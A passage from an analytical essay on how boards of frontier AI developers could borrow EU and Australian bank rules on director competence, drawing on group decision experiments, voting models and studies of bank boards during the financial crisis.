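The EU's rules are a response to the financial crisis. ESMA and EBA write that weak oversight and challenge by supervising directors contributed to excessive risk-taking at banks and investment firms. That is a good reason to want better boards, but it doesn't show that these rules produce them.

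The new EU guidelines were still a draft as of July, and the final wording may differ. They take effect six months after publication in all the EU's languages, so they are unlikely to apply before 2027.

### What each member must know

The EU's individual test covers the same fourteen subjects as its collective test. Each member needs an "appropriate understanding" of the areas that colleagues handle, and those areas include every subject on the list for the board as a whole. A director may know much less about a subject than a colleague does, but must know something about it. In the notation used earlier, b(j) is above zero for all fourteen.

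ESMA and EBA want banks to look at what a person actually did, not just at their degree or years in a job, because the same job title can involve very different work at a small, simple bank and at a large, complex one. India, by contrast, exempts some people from its exam based on their years in certain jobs.

The standard also depends on the role. Executives need enough practical experience of management, and short spells in management are not sufficient by themselves. Non-executives may have learned what they need in a university or a public body, or by managing or supervising a company of any kind, as long as they can challenge the executives. An AI developer could adopt this rule and still appoint a computer science professor who has never run a business as a non-executive.

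The draft requires a specialist in one subject, compliance with anti-money-laundering law. The member responsible for it must have good knowledge and relevant experience of the subject, but management as a whole keeps final responsibility. An AI developer could do the same for model safety.

### What the board must cover together

The left-hand column of the table lists the fourteen subjects as ESMA and EBA wrote them for banks, and the right-hand column gives the suggested nearest equivalent at a frontier AI developer.

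| Subject in the EU draft | Nearest equivalent at a frontier AI developer |
| --- | --- |
| The business and its main risks | What the models can do and how they could cause harm |
| Each material activity | Training models, releasing them and selling access |
| Financial and capital markets, solvency and models | How developers train and test AI models |
| Accounting and financial reporting | The same |
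| Risk management, compliance and internal audit | The company's safety rules, and checks on whether staff follow them |
| Information technology and security, including the AI Act | Protecting the weights, and the Act's duties for developers |
| Local, regional and global markets | Competition, including from developers abroad |
| Law and regulation | AI laws and liability for harm |
| Managerial skills and experience | The same |
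| Experience of building a culture of probing and challenge | The same, above all for release decisions |
| Strategic planning | How much computing power to buy, and when to release |
| Managing groups of companies | Dealing with any non-profit or trust that has power over the company |
| Environmental, social and governance risks | Effects on the public, and energy use |
| Digital operational resilience | Keeping services running through an attack or a failure |

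AI appears by name only in the technology entry, and only through the requirements of the AI Act. A bank might think it could meet this criterion with a lawyer who knows the Act but has little idea how a model works. The regulators' introduction to the draft calls a "thorough understanding" of AI applications and their risks essential, but the criteria are less explicit. This matters less at a bank, where AI supports the business. A frontier developer would have to put AI at the top of the list and state that the board must understand the technology as well as the law.

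Some of the collective criteria concern behaviour. Members must together be able to present their views and influence the board's decisions, and a later reassessment should check that no individual or small group dominates those decisions. The regulators evidently recognised that an expert adds little to a board if they cannot persuade the other members. The check on domination might be the hardest part of the test for an AI developer whose chief executive is a powerful founder.

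The draft also tells banks to judge boards partly by their record. A bank should ask whether the board's past decisions show that it understood money laundering risks and environmental, social and governance risks. An AI developer could do the same for model releases by going back to an earlier safety report and checking whether the directors had asked about the weaknesses that later mattered. This would be more informative than a list of qualifications, though a board can make a sensible decision by luck.

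### Correcting a gap

The consequences of failing depend on the test. A bank should not appoint a candidate who falls short individually, and should replace a sitting director who does. The exception is for shortcomings in knowledge, skills or experience that are easy to remedy, provided the bank addresses them. If the board falls short collectively, the bank has more choice. It can recruit, replace or train members, or move responsibilities between them, as long as it acts in good time. ESMA and EBA add that a collective weakness does not necessarily make any particular member unsuitable.

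The eight non-technical directors on the example board of nine would fail the individual test. If a short course were enough for them to pass, the company could keep all eight. If not, the company would have to replace almost the entire board under a literal reading of the rule, and a developer adopting it would need a transition period to avoid that.

Now suppose the eight have learned the basics and the safety researcher resigns. Each of the eight would still pass an individual test of basic literacy, but nobody left on the board would know the technical subject well. Under the EU draft, a departure triggers a new assessment of the whole board, which should reveal the gap.

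A material change in the bank's business model, strategy or appetite for risk also triggers a new collective assessment. Otherwise, significant banks reassess every year and other banks every two years. For an AI developer, a model with a dangerous new ability is the obvious extra trigger. The board might have to decide within weeks whether to release it, so a yearly review could easily come too late.

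The draft also links the two tests when someone joins the board. The bank assesses the candidate and the board during the same period, asks what the candidate would add, and checks whether the board's specialised committees have the right members. The committee check would be valuable at a company where a safety committee makes the important decisions.

Under the EU design, the executives decide how to deal with a weakness that a reassessment finds, which would suit an AI developer badly. The supervising members or their nomination committee make recommendations, and the executives must record their reasons if they reject one. If the supervising members wanted two more safety specialists, the executives could refuse, even though those specialists would examine the executives' own proposals. A developer that copied the EU design should give the final decision on such recommendations to the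 supervising members or to whoever elects them.

### Australia's change of course

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) supervises the country's banks, insurers and pension funds. In March 2025 it proposed that each of them document the skills its board needs overall and the skills each director needs, compare these with the skills the directors have, and fill the gaps through training, succession planning and appointments. APRA's *Governance Review Discussion Paper* listed directors' skills and capabilities among the main areas of weakness.

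AICD (2025), the professional body for Australian company directors, supported a matrix of the board's collective skills but warned that a narrow set of obligations on individual skills could undermine the board's collective accountability and decision-making. This could happen if company documents describe one director as the cybersecurity specialist and the others come to treat security as that person's responsibility.

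This is a good objection to giving each seat its own speciality, but a weak one to requiring the same minimum knowledge of every director. If all directors understand the basics of security, they have less excuse for leaving the subject to a colleague.

Committees of the Law Council of Australia, which represents the country's lawyers, objected for a different reason. They argued that boards complying with APRA's existing standard should already avoid the shortcomings APRA had described, and that the failings of a few did not justify more prescriptive rules for all. The argument is reasonable where a regulator can enforce such a standard. It does not apply well to AI developers incorporated in Delaware, where corporation law sets no competence standard for directors.

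In October 2025, APRA's *Governance review update* clarified that companies would not have to define the skills needed for each director's role. They would still need a "credible and documented view" of the skills the board required and of those that all its members must have. So APRA dropped separate requirements for each role but kept both a collective test and a minimum for every director.

The draft standard followed on 16 June 2026. According to APRA's *Governance Review Consultation Paper* (2026), each board would have to keep a skills matrix with clear assessment criteria and proficiency levels, and act on any gaps it found. The company would also have to consider the skills in the matrix when judging whether a director was "fit and proper", the Australian term for individual suitability. A shortfall would not automatically disqualify a director. APRA declined to prescribe particular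 skills because it considered boards best placed to decide what they need. *APRA moves forward with major governance reforms* (Plunket, 2026), written for the directors' institute, said the draft went less far than the original proposals but would still be a major shift.

AICD's *submission on proposed changes to APRA’s governance and fit and proper requirements* (2026) welcomed the collective matrix but opposed including directors' "behavioural attributes", which it said would make the matrix subjective. It also said that requiring proficiency ratings that could be "measured and verified" was too prescriptive.

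The complaint about behaviour has some merit, because willingness to challenge a chief executive is hard to score in a table. The EU draft handles that willingness mainly through its separate test of each member's independence of mind. The complaint about ratings is less convincing, because a matrix of ratings that nobody can verify mostly records what directors think of themselves and each other.

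APRA issued the final standard on 26 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2028. APRA's *Changes to governance* (2026) describes the standard as stronger and more modern but less prescriptive and more flexible, which does not make clear whether it kept the verified ratings. A draft guide to applying the standard is out for consultation.

### What the combined rule adds

A simple voting model shows what each half of the rule contributes. Suppose there is a right answer on whether to release an AI model, and that an expert finds it 80% of the time, a literate director 60% and an uninformed director 50%. The nine directors vote independently, and the board is right if at least five of them vote correctly. The chance of this is the probability that exactly e experts vote correctly times the probability that at least 5 − e of the other directors do, summed over every possible e.

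| Experts on the board | Others uninformed | Others literate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50% | 73% |
| One | 58% | 78% |
| Three | 74% | 86% |

A board with three experts and six uninformed directors does about as well as one with nine literate directors and no expert. A board with three experts and six literate directors does clearly better than either. The percentages depend on invented figures, but in this model improving any director's judgement always helps the board, whichever test led to the improvement.

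The model leaves out discussion among directors, and including it could weaken the case for literacy. If the six uninformed directors simply followed the majority of the three experts, the board would be right 90% of the time, more often than if those six were literate and made up their own minds. That figure holds only if the experts make independent mistakes. If all three had learned the same flawed method and always agreed, the board would be right 80% of the time, compared with 81% if the other six were literate and judged independently.

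So the arithmetic makes a stronger case for several experts than for a literate majority. The best argument for literacy is that deference works only if directors defer to the right people, and an uninformed director might well follow the chief executive instead of the experts. A literate director is more likely to notice when the chief executive's answer does not address the experts' concern.

### The cost, and a bar without a level

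The usual objections are that a combined rule costs more than a single test and still doesn't specify how much directors must know.

APRA estimated that its reforms would be broadly cost-neutral for the industry as a whole. But part of the saving comes from no longer requiring companies to submit forms for 6,000 people, so the estimate doesn't show that the skills requirements would cost little. AICD argued that some of the draft's requirements risked adding to the regulatory burden without a matching benefit.

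A frontier AI developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can easily afford a skills matrix and a yearly review, but is constrained by the supply of suitable people. On the invented figures used earlier, one candidate in five could fill a seat reserved for a technical specialist under a collective test alone. Under a combined rule, that person must also understand the basics of security, policy and commerce. Four in five candidates meet that standard in each field, so about one in ten would qualify for the seat. This roughly halves the pool, which is a real drawback, but requiring expertise in all four fields would shrink it far more.

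The complaint about the undefined level is harder to answer. The EU draft names the subjects but requires only an "appropriate" understanding of each and a "sufficient" number of knowledgeable members. The Australian draft requires proficiency levels but leaves the choice of skills to the board. A determined company could comply with either draft while requiring very little of its directors.

Regulators have a reason for leaving this open, since a small savings bank and a global investment bank do not need the same board. A precise standard can also be a poor one, as India's exam suggests. A detailed technical standard for AI could be out of date within a year.

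Vague wording works better in banking because the EU's bank supervisors also assess directors and can block or remove those they find unsuitable. An AI developer that voluntarily adopted the same words would have no outside supervisor to interpret them. Its board would decide what "appropriate" meant and might be tempted to conclude that its current members already qualified.

The developer would therefore have to write down what the bank rules leave open. For model safety, it could require every director to explain the test results, as suggested earlier, and at least three non-executives to have designed or reviewed such tests. People could reasonably argue for a different task or number, but an outside reviewer could check whether the board met both requirements, and shareholders or the public could see if the company later weakened them.

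## Whether one director's expertise reaches the board's decision

A collective test measures what directors know before a meeting. That knowledge helps only if directors share it in discussion and it affects the vote. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how groups use information that only one member has, and the groups in their experiments have mostly used it poorly.

### Hidden profiles

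Stasser and Titus (1985) started this research with an experiment reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad. The rest of each profile was neutral. Anyone who read the full profiles had good reason to choose A.

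In 18 groups, every member read everything. In the other 38, the researchers split up the information so that each member read only two of A's eight good points but all four of the bad ones, along with a flattering picture of at least one rival. The four members still had the full profiles between them, so they could have pooled what they knew and worked out that A was best. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile.

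The fully informed groups chose A 83% of the time. The groups with split information chose it only 18% of the time (seven of 38), even though the researchers had warned everyone that their colleagues might have different information. Support for A fell during discussion, from 25% of members to 20% in one version of the split condition and from 21% to 17% in the other.

Stasser and Titus give two reasons. People tend to argue for the option they already prefer, and a fact that everyone knows has more chances to come up. If each of the n people who know a fact independently has a probability p of mentioning it, the chance that it comes up is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 30% on a board of nine, a fact in everyone's papers comes up 96% of the time, a fact known to three directors 66%, and a fact known only to the safety researcher 30%.

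The experiment also hints at how many informed people a group needs. All seven groups that overcame the split information happened to start with at least two members who favoured A. In the 25 groups across the experiment that started with three members backing one candidate and one backing another, the lone member's candidate never won. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not set out to vary how many supporters A had, but the results are discouraging for a board that relies on one expert.

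### Later experiments

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years of research. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024) reports their finding that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than fully informed groups. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) gives two correlations from the same meta-analysis. Decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much of the unshared information members brought up, but only 0.25 with how much their discussion focused on it. For a board, this suggests that the safety researcher needs to raise every concern, and that it matters less whether those concerns take up most of the meeting.

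Paying people to get the answer right does not seem to solve the problem. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave every characteristic of the candidates a numerical rating, so that group members could not disagree about what counted as good, and paid members for choosing the best candidate. The groups chose the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

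A board can hear everything its members know and still make the wrong decision. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated in 2010 that almost half of all groups would still fail if members exchanged all their information, because people give more weight to facts that fit what they already think. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, groups that discussed the facts before anyone stated a preference found the right answer 40% of the time, compared with 7% for groups that started with their preferences. A board could easily do the same by having directors hear and discuss the safety evidence before the chief executive says whether to release the model.

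Nicholson and colleagues found that groups exchanged information better and made better decisions when asked to imagine that their decision had gone badly wrong and to explain why. Assigning people to argue for each option has a weaker record. In one study it brought out more unshared information but did not lead to better choices.

A real board would probably miss something important less often than the groups in these experiments did. Students in the experiments usually don't know who has the missing information, whereas everyone on the example board knows who the safety researcher is. Earlier work found that groups shared more and decided better when members knew who was informed about what. Directors can also read papers in advance, question staff and postpone a decision.

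In one respect, these experiments understate the difficulty a board faces. The students could understand any fact about a candidate as soon as someone mentioned it, whereas the retired diplomat on a board may hear the safety researcher's warning and still not know how serious it is.

Sharika and colleagues also told their groups of students that exactly one candidate was the most suitable, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed chose correctly. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* raises the possibility that groups overlook less information when they believe a right answer exists. Directors deciding on a release rarely have that assurance, and may not find out for months whether they were right.

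### Nine votes and one expert

Even if the expert speaks up and everyone listens, the other directors may outvote the expert. In the earlier model of nine independent votes, suppose instead that one director is an expert who is right 90% of the time and the other eight are each right 55% of the time.

The board needs five correct votes. If the expert is right, at least four of the other eight must be right as well, which happens 74% of the time. If the expert is wrong, at least five of them must be right, which happens 48% of the time. The chance that the board is right is therefore

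0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.48 ≈ 0.71.

The board decides correctly about 71% of the time, and would do so much more often if it let the expert decide alone. When the expert votes correctly, the other directors outvote them 26% of the time.

If the eight learn enough to be right 70% of the time, the board is right about 93% of the time, and the others outvote a correct expert only 6% of the time. A board of nine such directors with no expert is right about 90% of the time. Literacy helps more here than in the earlier example because it raises each director's accuracy by 15 percentage points instead of ten. Nobody has measured how often directors actually judge AI models correctly.

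The eight less informed directors could also copy the expert. On these figures they should do so even if all eight disagree with the expert, but this kind of deference worries some lawyers, and it depends on knowing whom to copy. Experiments on perception suggest that people are not good at knowing this. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* reports that pairs gained from making joint judgements when their abilities were similar, but lost when their abilities were unequal. Judging a faint signal is very different from judging a safety report, but a large gap in ability does seem to make it harder for two people to combine what they know.

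### When everyone reads the same briefing

The calculation assumes that directors make mistakes independently of one another. On a real board, most directors form their views from the same papers, written by the same managers. If those papers leave out a failed test, the omission can mislead the whole board.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how shared evidence limits the accuracy of a majority vote. If people vote independently and each is right more often than not, the chance of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. If they all rely on the same evidence, it approaches only the chance that the evidence is not misleading. Adding directors who rely on the same briefing therefore can't overcome the risk that the briefing is misleading.

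Suppose we change the nine-director example slightly, so that management's briefing is sound 80% of the time and misleading the rest. A literate director votes correctly 80% of the time after a sound briefing and 30% after a misleading one, which still averages 70%. A less informed director votes correctly about 61% of the time after a sound briefing and 30% after a misleading one, which averages 55%. The experts read the raw test results themselves, so they are right 90% of the time either way.

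| Board of nine | Independent votes | Shared briefing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One expert, eight at 55% | 71% | 69% |
| Three experts, six at 55% | 87% | 84% |
| Nine at 70%, no expert | 90% | 80% |
| One expert, eight at 70% | 93% | 82% |
| Three experts, six at 70% | 97% | 89% |

With one expert on the board, raising the other eight directors' accuracy from 55% to 70% makes the board 22 percentage points more likely to decide correctly if the votes are independent, but only 13 if the directors share a briefing. A board of three experts and six less informed directors does worse than one expert and eight literate directors when votes are independent, but slightly better when the directors share a briefing, because the experts have evidence from outside the briefing.

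That advantage depends on the experts having such evidence. If they read only management's summary, they will often make the same mistakes as the other directors. A frontier AI developer that recruits three safety specialists should therefore let them see the full test results and talk to the staff who ran the tests. The table also leaves out any help that literacy might give a director in spotting a misleading briefing. If it helps even a little, a literacy floor for all directors is worth more than the right-hand column shows.

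Teaching all the directors could make their mistakes more alike. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that voters' competence is in basic tension with their independence. If the company's own safety team teaches all nine directors how to read its reports, they will understand the reports better, but they may also pick up the team's blind spots.

A model of voting also leaves out how discussion can help. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. All three know the same two pieces of incriminating evidence, and each knows a different piece that points to innocence. Each would vote guilty alone, but if they shared everything they knew, they would have three pieces of evidence for innocence against two for guilt, and would acquit. A board that shares its information this way can do better than any figure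 in the table, but the hidden-profile experiments suggest that it shouldn't count on doing so.

### The three-director threshold

Evidence from actual boards is scarcer and comes from financial results. In the best-known study, MIT researchers including Peter Weill and Stephanie Woerner examined whether companies did better with "digitally savvy" directors. They defined these as directors whose experience and education had taught them how new technologies would affect a business over the next decade.

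*It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2019) used a computer search of 40,000 directors' biographies to identify digitally savvy directors from the words and phrases in them. Of 1,233 companies with revenue above $1 billion, 295 had at least three such directors. Relihan's *The one thing missing from your board of directors* reports that those companies had 38% higher revenue growth, 17% higher profit margins and 34% higher return on assets than the others. Companies with only one or two digitally savvy directors did no better than companies with none.

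One board chair told the researchers that a single such director had not changed much. When the board had two, "they talked mostly to each other", but with three, the subject came up in every board conversation. This fits the experiments rather well, though it is one person's recollection.

Woerner's *Digitally Savvy Boards* reports that the researchers repeated the analysis in 2024 on 2,788 companies and 28,779 directors. By the old criteria, 72% of boards now qualified, and the link with financial performance had disappeared. The team then replaced the search terms with a list that gave more weight to newer technologies, including all types of AI. By that standard, 26% of boards qualified, and their companies' return on equity averaged 10.9 percentage points above the industry average. The remaining companies averaged 3.8 points below it.

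The update supports a threshold of three less strongly than it first appears to, because Woerner explains that the team carried the rule of three or more directors over from 2019, and the briefing includes no new comparison of companies with one, two and three. The result also depends heavily on the choice of words, since one list produced no link and another produced a large one. The second list would be more convincing if the team had settled on it before seeing the results of the first.

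Neither round shows that the directors caused the better results. A company already growing through technology has more reason to recruit technologists and finds it easier to attract them. The AI-savvy boards in the 2024 sample also belonged to much more valuable companies, and large companies tend to have larger boards, which are more likely to include three people with any given expertise. The title of Weill, Woerner and Banner's later article, *AI-Savvy Boards Drive Superior Performance*, claims more than such a comparison can support. Stronger evidence would come from following similar companies over time to see whether those that added a third expert then outperformed the others.

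The MIT centre's funding is another reason for some caution. Its member organisations pay for its research, according to the summary page for Banner's *Assessing the Impact of a Digitally Savvy Board on Company Performance*, and they include firms such as Cognizant and Avanade that sell technology services. The finding may still be right, but it would be good to see someone else reproduce it.

### Boards whose skills overlap

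The other field study looked at the full range of directors' skills. Since 2010, American listed companies have had to explain why they chose each director. In *Director skill sets*, Adams, Akyol and Verwijmeren (2018) used these explanations to sort directors' skills into 20 categories, such as finance, law, technology and risk management. Their sample had 3,218 yearly observations of 1,031 companies from 2010 to 2013, and left out utilities and financial firms. The average director had about three skills, and the typical board covered ten of the 20 categories.

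Boards that covered more skills tended to oversee companies with a lower Tobin's Q, which roughly compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets in the accounts. *Greater skills diversity on boards might actually be worse for business*, the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that an increase from 10 skills to 13 was associated with a Tobin's Q about 2.4% lower.

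Adams and colleagues suspected that directors with little in common have trouble communicating, so they measured how concentrated each board's skills were. Their measure is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of all the directors' listed skills that falls in category k. It is zero if every skill on the board is in finance, and 0.9 if the skills are spread evenly over ten categories. Companies whose boards scored lower, and so had more overlap in skills, generally had a higher Tobin's Q. This is some evidence against the view that a board improves with every category of skill it adds.

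Investors also reacted slightly better when a departing director had a skill that no colleague shared. The share-price reaction over five days was 0.96 percentage points higher than for other departures. Across the 343 departures compared, the difference is significant only at the 10% level, so it could easily be chance.

Adams and colleagues tried harder than most researchers on boards to separate cause from effect. A struggling company might recruit directors with more varied skills because it needs advice, in which case poor performance would cause the variety. They therefore looked for factors that might affect a board's skills without otherwise affecting the company's value, such as a headquarters near a major airport, which makes it easier to recruit directors from elsewhere. They estimated that about three extra skills cut Tobin's Q by 32%, but called this "clearly too large" and treated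 only its direction as informative. Even the direction is uncertain, because an airport could help a company in other ways too.

The study is also weaker evidence for a floor for all than it seems. Two directors who both know marketing have overlapping skills, but both may know nothing about technology. A floor would create a particular kind of overlap, in which everyone shares the basics of the most important subjects, and Adams and colleagues did not test that. Their data also can't show what happens to a board without a specialist in the most important field, at least when that field is finance, because every board in the sample had someone with financial skills.

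Both field studies measure success by profits or market value. A frontier AI developer might raise both by releasing a dangerous model ahead of its rivals, and a board that stopped the release could look like a failure by these measures. The studies are therefore weaker evidence on whether a board would make a safe decision than on whether several directors can change what a board discusses or whether shared knowledge helps directors work together.

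### One expert, several experts, or a floor

A lone expert seems unlikely to sway the board's decision. The safety researcher on the example board may not raise the crucial fact, may raise it and convince nobody, or may convince some directors and still lose the vote. Appointing the researcher is still better than appointing no expert, but the company shouldn't treat the technical column as filled.

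A second expert probably brings the largest improvement, because someone else can then confirm that the first expert's concern is real. The experiment by Stasser and Titus suggests this, but the chair in the MIT study found that two experts were not enough. Three is a sensible target for a board of nine, and it would satisfy the "sufficient number" that EU bank regulators want in each area. But no study has established that three is the right number, and three experts who rely on the same summary from management may be little more useful than one.

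The case for a minimum level of understanding among all directors rests more on reasoning than on data, because no experiment described here compared groups whose members all understood the subject with groups in which only the expert did. Still, even three experts on a board of nine need other directors' votes, so I would give the first spare seat to a second expert and start teaching the other directors the basics at the same time.

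## What bank failures show about expert and inexpert boards

The financial crisis of 2007–2008 tested bank boards harder than normal business does, because it exposed risks that had looked profitable for years. Researchers have since compared banks whose directors knew finance with banks whose directors did not, and they disagree about which boards did worse.

### German supervisory boards

Hau and Thum (2009), in *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, looked up the careers of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks at the start of 2008. They scored each person on 14 yes-or-no questions, three about education, six about finance experience and five about management experience. They then compared each board's average score with the bank's losses and write-downs from January 2007 to September 2008, which they could establish for 25 of the banks.

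Thirteen of the 29 banks were state-owned, and politicians and officials held many of the seats on their boards. Among the directors who represented the owners at private banks, 37% had worked in a bank and 21% had experience of American financial markets, where the crisis began. At state-owned banks, the figures were 14% and 3%. The state-owned banks lost about three times as much as the private banks, relative to their size.

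Of the scores for education, finance and management, only the finance score had a statistically significant link with losses. Hau and Thum estimate that one standard deviation more financial experience went with losses 46% lower relative to assets, but they treat a change in a logarithm as a percentage change. Their coefficient of −1.083 times the standard deviation of 0.428 is −0.46, and e^(−0.46) is about 0.63, so the implied reduction is about 37%. That is still large, although financial experience explained only about 15% of the variation in losses between banks.

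Hau and Thum suggest that directors who understand finance may stop bad investments or may choose better executives. They find the second explanation more consistent with anecdotes about supervisory boards, which seldom examine investment strategy closely. If they are right, an AI developer's technical directors would be valuable partly because they could recognise a careful chief executive, even if they never caught an error in a safety report.

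Risk-taking might also lead to inexpert boards, because a reckless chief executive has reason to want directors who ask few questions. Hau and Thum therefore predicted each board's expertise from state ownership and the share of political appointees, which a chief executive can't control, and found that lower expertise still went with larger losses. But this method works only if state ownership affects losses only through the board. Some observers thought that Germany's state banks had no viable business and bought risky securities to make up for it, which could have caused heavy losses under any board.

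The study offers little help in choosing between a minimum standard for each director and a test of the board as a whole, because average scores hide how experience is spread among directors. A board with three finance veterans and nine novices can score the same as one on which everyone knows a little about finance. Hau and Thum had too few banks in their sample to distinguish between these two kinds of board.

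### HBOS

HBOS, a large British bank, needed emergency funding from the Bank of England on 1 October 2008. It recorded £52.6 billion of losses on its loans and securities from 2008 to 2011. Two British regulators, the FCA and PRA, concluded in *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015) that the non-executive directors as a group lacked sufficient experience and knowledge of banking. Of the twelve who served in the years under review, one had a background in banking, and he joined in May 2007. Two others had worked elsewhere in financial services or in a bank's legal department. All twelve had done well in their own fields and knew how boards worked.

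The head of the corporate division repeatedly told the board that the division's loans were of good quality, while the board received a growing list of very large loans to companies with weak credit ratings. The FCA and PRA found no evidence that anyone challenged him about this. The non-executive who chaired the division's risk committee described his earlier knowledge of banking as "only in terms of companies borrowing and arranging overdraft facilities".

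Sir Charles Dunstone, who chaired HBOS's risk committee for retail banking, told a parliamentary inquiry that he relied on business experience and common sense, alongside the other expertise on the board. He agreed that a more informed view of the risk controls would have to come from someone else. A collective approach allows board members to rely on each other's expertise in this way, but HBOS had almost nobody else on its board who could provide that view.

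Three of HBOS's executive directors did have significant experience of corporate banking, all of it at HBOS or Bank of Scotland, one of the two companies that had merged to form HBOS. All three had worked in jobs that took risks, but none had worked in risk management. Two of them were running the corporate and international divisions when the bank failed. Those divisions' losses came to 18% and 25% of their loans, compared with 3% in retail banking. The people overseeing these executives did not know enough to object. A test of the whole board's combined expertise would have counted the executives' experience in HBOS's favour, which is a good argument for assessing supervising members separately, as the EU draft does.

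John Mack, a former treasurer of Bank of America, was the only banker among HBOS's non-executives, and he joined less than a year and a half before the failure. He recalled telling the chairman and the chief executive that HBOS's liquidity, its supply of ready money, worried him whatever the rules allowed. The chairman said the search for a banker had been long and difficult because senior people at other large banks had conflicts of interest. The FCA and PRA replied that HBOS might have found someone sooner if it had looked for a person who knew the "nuts and bolts" of banking instead of a former top executive. An AI developer could likewise approach people who have run safety tests, not just those who have led a rival's research.

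HBOS is only one case, and investigators examined it after the bank had failed. The FCA and PRA describe the board's composition as typical of a large British bank at the time, so banks that survived presumably had similar boards. They also blame a culture of growth, poor data and crowded agendas. A typical board meeting covered nine to sixteen items in two to three hours, or roughly eight to twenty minutes each, and even a board of bankers would have struggled with that. Former non-executives, including the chairman, complained in a statement reported by City A.M. that the regulators had played down the "unforeseen and unforeseeable" effect of the crisis. They had their reputations to defend, but hindsight probably does make the warnings look clearer than they were.

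### American banks with more financial experts

Minton, Taillard and Williamson's *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (2014) found nearly the opposite of the German result. US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis and did worse during it.

*Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), the working paper behind the article, covers 193 to 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with assets above $1 billion. Minton and colleagues counted independent directors as experts if they had worked mainly in a financial institution, in professional investing, in a finance job at another kind of company, or in teaching a subject such as finance or economics. Experts' average share of independent directors rose from 22% to 27% over the period. Only 12% of the experts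 were commercial bankers.

Institutions with more experts on their boards had more volatile share prices before the crisis, and the larger banks among them held less capital to absorb losses. During the crisis, one standard deviation more expertise was associated with a further 5% drop in share returns, compared with an average drop of 40% across the sample. This link disappeared in the full sample once Minton and colleagues allowed for differences in property lending and funding, but it remained among the larger institutions. They found no sign that powerful chief executives had picked friendly experts to approve their plans, but could not rule out that banks with an appetite for risk had also recruited more experts.

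In a 2011 summary of the work, Minton and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Experts may be more willing to take risks with complex instruments because they are familiar with them, or they may understand all too well what shareholders gain from risk. In a made-up example of the second explanation, a bank has assets of 100 and owes 92, so its shareholders own the remaining 8. It can make a safe investment or a risky one with even odds.

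| Choice | Assets afterwards | Left for shareholders | Loss to lenders or taxpayers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 102 | 10 | 0 |
| Risky, and it goes well | 115 | 23 | 0 |
| Risky, and it goes badly | 85 | 0 | 7 |

The risky choice leaves assets of 100 on average, less than the safe choice does. But it leaves shareholders with 11.5 on average instead of 10, because they can't lose more than their stake. A director who works for the shareholders and understands the numbers should prefer the risky choice. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake, and a better-informed director would only find such bets more easily. Hau and Thum knew about this problem but thought it probably mattered less than poor monitoring. They may have been right about Germany, where so many boards included politicians.

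Not all the German evidence is consistent with theirs. Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck (2015), in *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking*, studied 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the supervisory board took more risk and performed no better. They suspect overconfidence among the entrepreneurs on these boards, whose financial knowledge may have led them to trust their own judgement of a bank too much.

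### Overconfidence when conditions are new

Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When Experts Become Liabilities*, studied outright bank failure. Their data covered more than 1,300 American community banks over 17 years, according to IESE (2016), the business school where Almandoz worked. They measured the proportion of "domain experts" on each board, meaning directors who had spent their careers mainly in banking. That definition is much narrower than the American definition of a financial expert above, which would include an accountant at a carmaker.

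The researchers predicted that banks with a higher proportion of bankers on their boards would be more likely to fail when decisions were especially uncertain, either because the bank was growing fast or because its markets were hard to predict. IESE reports a clear link between expert-heavy boards and failure. In a post about the research, Almandoz contrasts a board where five of the ten directors are bankers with a board that has only two. The warning is about boards dominated by bankers, and IESE still thinks a bank should probably have at least a couple of bankers on its board.

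The proposed explanation is that experts gain confidence from familiar cases and carry it into unfamiliar ones, where their judgement is no better than anyone else's. In an article quoted by The Trusted Professional, an accountants' newspaper, Almandoz and Tilcsik write that new or ambiguous conditions make expert overconfidence "especially severe". Such conditions require flexible thinking and some disagreement, and directors with the same training may show too little of either. They can easily dismiss a lone outsider's naive question when most of them know the standard answer.

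Other explanations are possible. For example, a bank that plans to grow quickly may recruit bankers to its board to help it do so, and the plan could then explain both the board's makeup and the failure.

### Later studies

Newer studies mostly find that banks with expert boards do better, at least on profits. Hau, Radach and Thum (2024), in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?*, tabulate studies of bank boards published since the crisis. Among the recent ones, de Andres and colleagues (2020) on Spain and Al-Matari and colleagues (2022) on Saudi Arabia linked directors' experience of financial markets to a higher return on assets. Magnis and colleagues (2023) studied 125 banks in eight countries and found better performance but mixed effects on risk.

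Fernandes and Fich (2023) come closest to contradicting the American result, since they studied 479 American banks over nearly the same years. Financial experience that outside directors had gained at the bank itself was associated with better share returns, more capital and fewer government bailouts. Experience from elsewhere had no clear effect. In 2010, Minton and colleagues attributed their disagreement with an early version of this research to differences in samples, controls and the definition of expertise, which Fernandes and Fich had measured in years of banking experience. If the direction of the result depends on such choices, neither version is strong evidence.

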